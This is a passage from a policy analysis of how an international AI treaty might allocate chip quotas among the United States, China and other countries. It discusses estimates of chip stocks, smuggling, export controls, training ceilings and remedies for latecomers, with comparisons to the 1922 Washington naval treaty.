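| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. A quota based on ownership would leave OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on the companies that rent them chips, two of which compete with them. A quota based on use would require cloud companies to report what every large customer was running, or at least how much it was renting.

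### Hidden chips

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the Chinese figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods: adding up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, and estimating sales on the Chinese grey market. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. Including smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total from 5.5 per cent to between 7 and 13 per cent.

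Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) makes a newer, higher claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, this is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range for a year earlier.

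Smuggled chips would be awkward for both governments. If quotas were based on existing holdings, China would gain by declaring its smuggled chips, and the United States would have to decide whether to count chips obtained in breach of its export controls.

Ordinary mistakes in estimating chip stocks can be as large as a country's stock. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Chinese companies legally owned. Epoch's survey of individual sites offers a partial check on such estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the survey covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026.

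### American and Chinese shares counted three ways

The table below applies three baselines to the two countries by location. Only the first is close to a measurement.

| What the count includes | United States, millions of H100-equivalents | China, millions | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered by the end of 2025 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 14% |
| The same, plus unfinished sites at half credit | 19.5 | 2.5 | 13% |
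| Announced plans, with Anthropic's contracts as the only American ones | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Announced plans, with other American contracts worth twice Anthropic's | 90 | 10 | 11% |

The first row is a proxy for installed chips, for which there is no separate figure. It is calculated by applying the customs shares of 72 and 10 per cent to an assumed world stock of 20 million. The Chinese result, 2 million, is close to the 1.8 million obtained by adding Epoch's totals for legal and smuggled chips.

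No public survey covers unfinished sites in both countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters to 2030 but left out China for lack of information. The second row therefore uses later chip deliveries as a substitute. A large data centre takes up to two years to build, so nearly all the chips delivered in the first half of 2026 must have gone to sites that already existed or were under construction at the start of the year. If deliveries grew at recent rates, they came to roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in those six months.

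*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's customs study, puts the American share of new computing power in that half-year at 78 per cent. The table uses an assumed 8 per cent for China, which keeps its share of the non-American total about the same as before. It then counts only half of each amount, on the assumption that the sites were half finished on average.

Both rows for announced plans use a Chinese government target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, reported in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the target does not specify the precision. It equals about 10 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 million in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The 16-bit reading is more likely. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese official's figure of 1,590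 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025. That comes to 1.6 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly close to the independent estimates, but only 0.8 million in 8-bit.

The American side has no national target, so the table converts Anthropic's $895 billion in contracts into chips. It assumes that half the money pays for servers, that all the servers go to American sites, and that they cost $17,700 per H100-equivalent. That price comes from a smuggling case in which $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. On these assumptions, Anthropic's contracts would pay for 25 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had at the end of 2025. The last row doubles that figure as a guess at the total once other American companies' contracts are included.

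Unfinished sites barely affect the ratio between the two countries, unlike the unfinished ships of 1921, because both countries were adding chips roughly in proportion to what they had. Announced plans put China at 5 to 25 per cent of the American total, depending on the precision of the Chinese target and the number of American contracts. These plans would be a very poor baseline, because a government or company could increase its share by announcing more. Negotiators who wanted to give some credit for future chips could limit it to money already paid, which is harder to inflate.

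### Ageing

AI chips become outdated much faster than battleships did. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Nvidia's new B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100 brought in less than a tenth.

Outright failure matters less for now. ChinaTalk did not subtract burnt-out chips from its total, but two-thirds of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Even if a tenth of the older chips had failed, the total would be only about 3 per cent too high. Under a cap, the stock would stop growing and its average age would rise, so a larger share would fail each year and the treaty would need a rule for replacing failed chips.

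That rule would depend on whether the quota limited the number of chips or their total computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by 65 per cent in units but doubled in computing power, so the average TPU shipped became about a fifth more powerful. A state that replaced Nvidia A100s from 2020 with the same number of B200s would multiply its computing power by eight without exceeding a quota on the number of chips.

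何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but 10 per cent of their computing power, which makes the average Chinese chip about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. If a treaty fixed China's share at 18 per cent of all chips and every state then replaced its stock with the same model, China would have 18 per cent of the computing power. If export controls instead kept its chips behind until those elsewhere were five times as powerful, it would have about 4 per cent.

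A quota in H100-equivalents would keep the shares of computing power fixed, but each quota would allow fewer chips as newer chips got faster. If quotas were counted in chips instead, the agreement would need to cap the speed of each chip, as the 1922 treaty capped the size of new ships.

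## Who would be held back by quotas based on today's chip stocks

Recent proposals for limiting AI mostly restrict what developers may do with chips and leave the chips with their owners. A treaty that let every owner keep its chips but slowed the production of new ones could still freeze present holdings into quotas that no one had argued for.

### Ceilings on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations on numbers), with the same ceiling for every state. The signatories would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Miotti expected them to lower it, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Governments would have to report their large concentrations of AI hardware but could keep them. One article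 commits governments to spreading the benefits of safe AI worldwide but gives no amounts.

A much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They cite the Washington treaty, which listed the ships to be scrapped, as a precedent for a limit below what the leaders already have. Unlike the treaty, their draft sets no ratio between states' holdings. Owners would keep their chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building, open to inspectors. A council made up at first of the United States and China could limit how many chips factories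 make each year, while allowing replacement and "modest expansion for approved applications". That clause has no rule for who would get the new chips.

The ceiling itself would do little to hold back latecomers. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach it, so a thousand would take about twelve days. At 2025 prices a thousand cost roughly $31 million, which almost any government could afford. But the leaders could keep running the models they had already trained, including those above the ceiling, just as Britain kept the *Hood* in 1922 although it was bigger than any new ship could be. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025, and developers have trained far stronger ones since. A country with more chips could also run more copies of these models, for more people.

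Scher and colleagues accept that the plan depends on governments acting early. They write that once a model can do much of AI research by itself, a treaty has to control running models as well as training them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 30 November 2026 that AI could be close to building better versions of itself without human involvement. If he is right, a treaty written now would have to limit how much computing each party uses, and the negotiators would have to decide how to divide it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) already lists quotas on computing use and limits on chip production as possible rules for a pause, though it bases the pause itself on a training threshold.

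### The American export caps

Of these schemes, the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 came closest to a system of national quotas. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy as many advanced American chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Each of the remaining countries could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027, so India got the same allowance as Switzerland.

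It also came close to keeping computing where it already was. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and the favoured countries combined, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. CSIS notes that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters in the favoured countries overall. For a country in the middle group, the 7 per cent limit could matter more than its own import allowance. Google could have put about 350,000 H100-equivalents from its end-of-2025 stock in one such country, seven times what that country could import for itself.

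A country held to an allowance of 50,000 H100s falls behind because everyone else's stock keeps growing. The allowance equalled 0.25 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and would equal 0.08 per cent a year later if the stock tripled again. If the leaders had frozen their own stocks too, the country would have kept its share. CSIS complains that the allowance shrinks with each new generation of chips, since 50,000 H100s equal only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. This is a little misleading, because the 13,000 newer chips would do the same amount of work.

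The US Commerce Department has formally rescinded the framework, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a different rule into force on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. They also need one for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the government aims to promote American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while preventing uses that threaten national security. In practice, this restrains China and its suppliers and leaves American companies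 free to add as many chips as they can buy.

### Limits on ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, regardless of what hardware its developers own. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not name the first limit or anyone to enforce it.

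They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published the company's own scores, even though this would show competitors how it compared with them.

A common limit is the least restrictive arrangement for latecomers, because the leaders have to stop at it while everyone below can catch up. It resembles the common upper limit that Japan asked for in 1934. But it would work only as well as the measure it relies on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures, an offer to collaborate, and objections. He argued that the score misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later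 stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. If he is right, a company at the limit could put its spare chips into reinforcement learning and keep improving its models. The companies with the most chips would then stay ahead even though the limit was the same for everyone.

Some leading AI companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Such pauses give latecomers time to catch up without putting them under a quota, but the leaders can end the pauses whenever they like.

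### China

Export controls have held down China's chip stock much as the First World War held down France's fleet. But China would have a stronger complaint than France had, because a chip treaty would have the United States asking China to accept a count that American policy had deliberately reduced.

A freeze at the end of 2025 would have left China with about 2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the roughly 10 million its government probably wants by 2030.

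China might still do better under a freeze than without one. In the first half of 2026 it had 14 units of computing power for every 100 American ones but was probably adding only about 10 for every 100, so it would fall further behind if both countries kept building at those rates. This argument, like the one Hughes used on Briand, depends on a forecast of what the leader would otherwise build. A Chinese government that expected its own factories to catch up soon would refuse a freeze, though Epoch AI's low projections for Huawei suggest that accepting would be wiser.

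The date of the count matters most to China, because the controls are still tightening. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026 the American government confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. The November rule then extended the controls to computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates is more than a third of all the computing they can use. If negotiators counted chips by who uses them, China would want a date before 19 November 2026, and each month's delay after that could lower China's total.

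China might accept a low count under the draft by Scher and colleagues because countries that joined could normally sell each other AI chips, which would undo much of the American embargo. China would also have a veto in the council and the same training ceiling as the United States. Scher and colleagues, who thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, admit that the agreement gives up the American lead. But sales of chip-making machines would need the council's consent, so the United States could still prevent China from buying the machines it would need to make better chips itself. Japan accepted its ratio in 1922 in return for a comparable agreement on fortifications.

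### India, the Gulf and Europe

Countries other than the United States and China together had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18 per cent of the world's stock. India has roughly a sixth of the world's people, so an equal division per person would give India alone about 3.4 million. A freeze at today's stocks would deny India most of that share.

A freeze also reduces a country's expected share only if its chip stock would otherwise have grown faster than the world's. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so a country whose stock only doubled that year lost a third of its share. A freeze would have preserved that share. Few countries can triple their stock year after year, so most would hold a larger share of a frozen total than of a growing one.

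Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are probably exceptions. According to CSIS, forecasters in early 2025 expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, multiplying by about 2.4 each year. Computing power would have grown faster, because newer chips do more work per watt. A freeze would make the Emirates' permission to import American chips almost worthless. Of all the latecomers, the Emirates have the best claim under Bovens's argument about investment in good faith, because they planned their campus with the approval of the United States, which would now be asking them to stop.

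In both countries much depends on who owns the chips. Under the November rule an American company can build freely in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company has to apply for a licence. Malaysia would get a large quota, based mostly on foreign-owned chips, if negotiators counted by location, but a very small one if they counted by owner.

Europe is richer but not obviously better placed. North America's planned data-centre capacity through 2027 was roughly four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. The Diffusion Framework also divided the European Union by capping seventeen members and leaving ten uncapped. The capped members included Poland and the Baltic states, which are some of the United States' most loyal allies. A freeze would protect Europe from a race it is losing, which is the argument Hughes made to the French in 1921, but it would also make Europe's dependence on American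 cloud companies permanent.

CSIS doubted that countries would accept this kind of protection, because telling a country that it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try. It expected the capped countries to build modest AI industries, perhaps on openly released Chinese models, and to drift away from the United States. The US government dropped the framework before anyone could test this prediction.

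A treaty run by the two leaders could cause similar resentment even without quotas. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²² operations, about a week on 16 H100s, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. An Indian university could easily need their permission. Another version of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is easier on outsiders. Requests go to an international agency and are approved if it doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can ask for more time. The council can also exempt a larger project by a two-thirds vote, so if it included countries besides the United States and China, no single member could block the exemption.

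### New firms

A company that had no chips at the baseline would get no quota. New companies already have to compete for scarce chips. Two or three manufacturers dominate the high-bandwidth memory that every advanced AI chip needs, and they presumably sell most of it to long-standing customers with large contracts. Under a freeze, a new company could no longer get chips by waiting its turn, and would have to rent them or buy part of another company's quota.

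Renting chips can work very well, as it has for OpenAI. But OpenAI found companies to rent from while the stock of chips was growing fast. An owner with a fixed stock would have to drop an existing customer, or use fewer chips itself, to take on a new one.

A ceiling on training would help new firms more than quotas would. The leaders would no longer need the chips they now use for large training runs, so chip rents might fall, and a newcomer could afford the largest run allowed. It would still lack the older, stronger models its rivals had kept. A small company that beats a large one usually does so by finding a better method, but Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that leads to better methods and restrict any training above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list.

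### Remedies and their costs

Negotiators could soften a chip freeze in several ways. The table applies three of them to the stocks at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | World total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain freeze | 14.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 72% |
| Growth allowance: the others double | 14.4 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 25.6 | 56% |
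| Later baseline: the others keep adding until mid-2026 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 22.8 | 63% |
| Retirement: the United States gives up a third, the others share it | 9.6 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 48% |

(The later baseline assumes that China added 1 million in those six months and everyone else 1.8 million, and that the American additions went to nobody.)

A growth allowance takes nothing directly from the leaders, but it raises the world total by 28 per cent in this example, which is a serious drawback if the total is what makes AI dangerous. More chips in more countries would also give inspectors more to watch. The Diffusion Framework attached conditions to growth. An approved company from a capped country could have had about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it met strict security rules and cut its ties to Chinese suppliers. A treaty could keep the security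 rules, but it could hardly require companies to cut ties to Chinese suppliers if China had signed.

The later baseline does less for China than the Kigali Amendment's later dates did for developing countries. A country that makes its own refrigerants can use the extra years as it likes. China depends partly on American chips, so if the United States refused licences during the extra months, China would gain little from them. If the United States granted the licences, every latecomer would buy as many chips as it could in the six months before the count, and smuggling would increase.

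Retiring chips is the only remedy in the table that helps latecomers without raising the total. The United States would give up 4.8 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $85 billion to replace at $17,700 each, but it would not have to give up its best chips. About a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was more than a year old. If the same was true in the United States, it could meet the whole reduction with chips it had bought before 2025. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors supervise the destruction, and a chip counts as working until they certify that it has been destroyed. Switching chips off under inspection would be cheaper but easier to reverse.

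The leaders could also shrink their stocks by replacing fewer chips, as Britain was to do with its capital ships under the Washington treaty. Chips wear out in a few years, so this would be quicker than with battleships. If a fifth of the American stock failed or became useless each year and the United States replaced only half of that, its stock would fall from 14.4 million to 8.5 million in five years without anyone destroying a working chip. This seems the most promising remedy, though the United States would have to keep to it through at least one presidential election.

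Shared access would let latecomers use computing power that others own. Scher and colleagues suggest it as a reward for joining, and it would cost the leaders little, since they could charge for it. But an owner can withdraw access quickly. The November rule on data centres serving Chinese companies took effect three days after BIS filed it. Before giving up the right to buy chips, a latecomer would need a guarantee in the treaty, and preferably some of the machines on its own territory.

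An expiry date would assure latecomers that their rank was temporary. The Washington treaty could end in 1936, and the Diffusion Framework's caps ran only through 2027. Scher and colleagues set no date because they want the halt to last until researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems of controlling AI. That is reasonable, since AI would not become safe just because a date had passed. A fixed date would also encourage everyone to prepare for a race, and a country can install chips much faster than it can build a battleship.

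Negotiators could instead let the shares expire and keep the cap. Governments would have to agree on a new division by a set year, and if they failed, a default such as shares proportional to population would apply. That default would give India and China a reason to sign and the United States a reason to bargain before the deadline. But the United States might refuse to sign because of it, so a milder default, such as a small yearly shift towards those shares, would have a better chance of being accepted.
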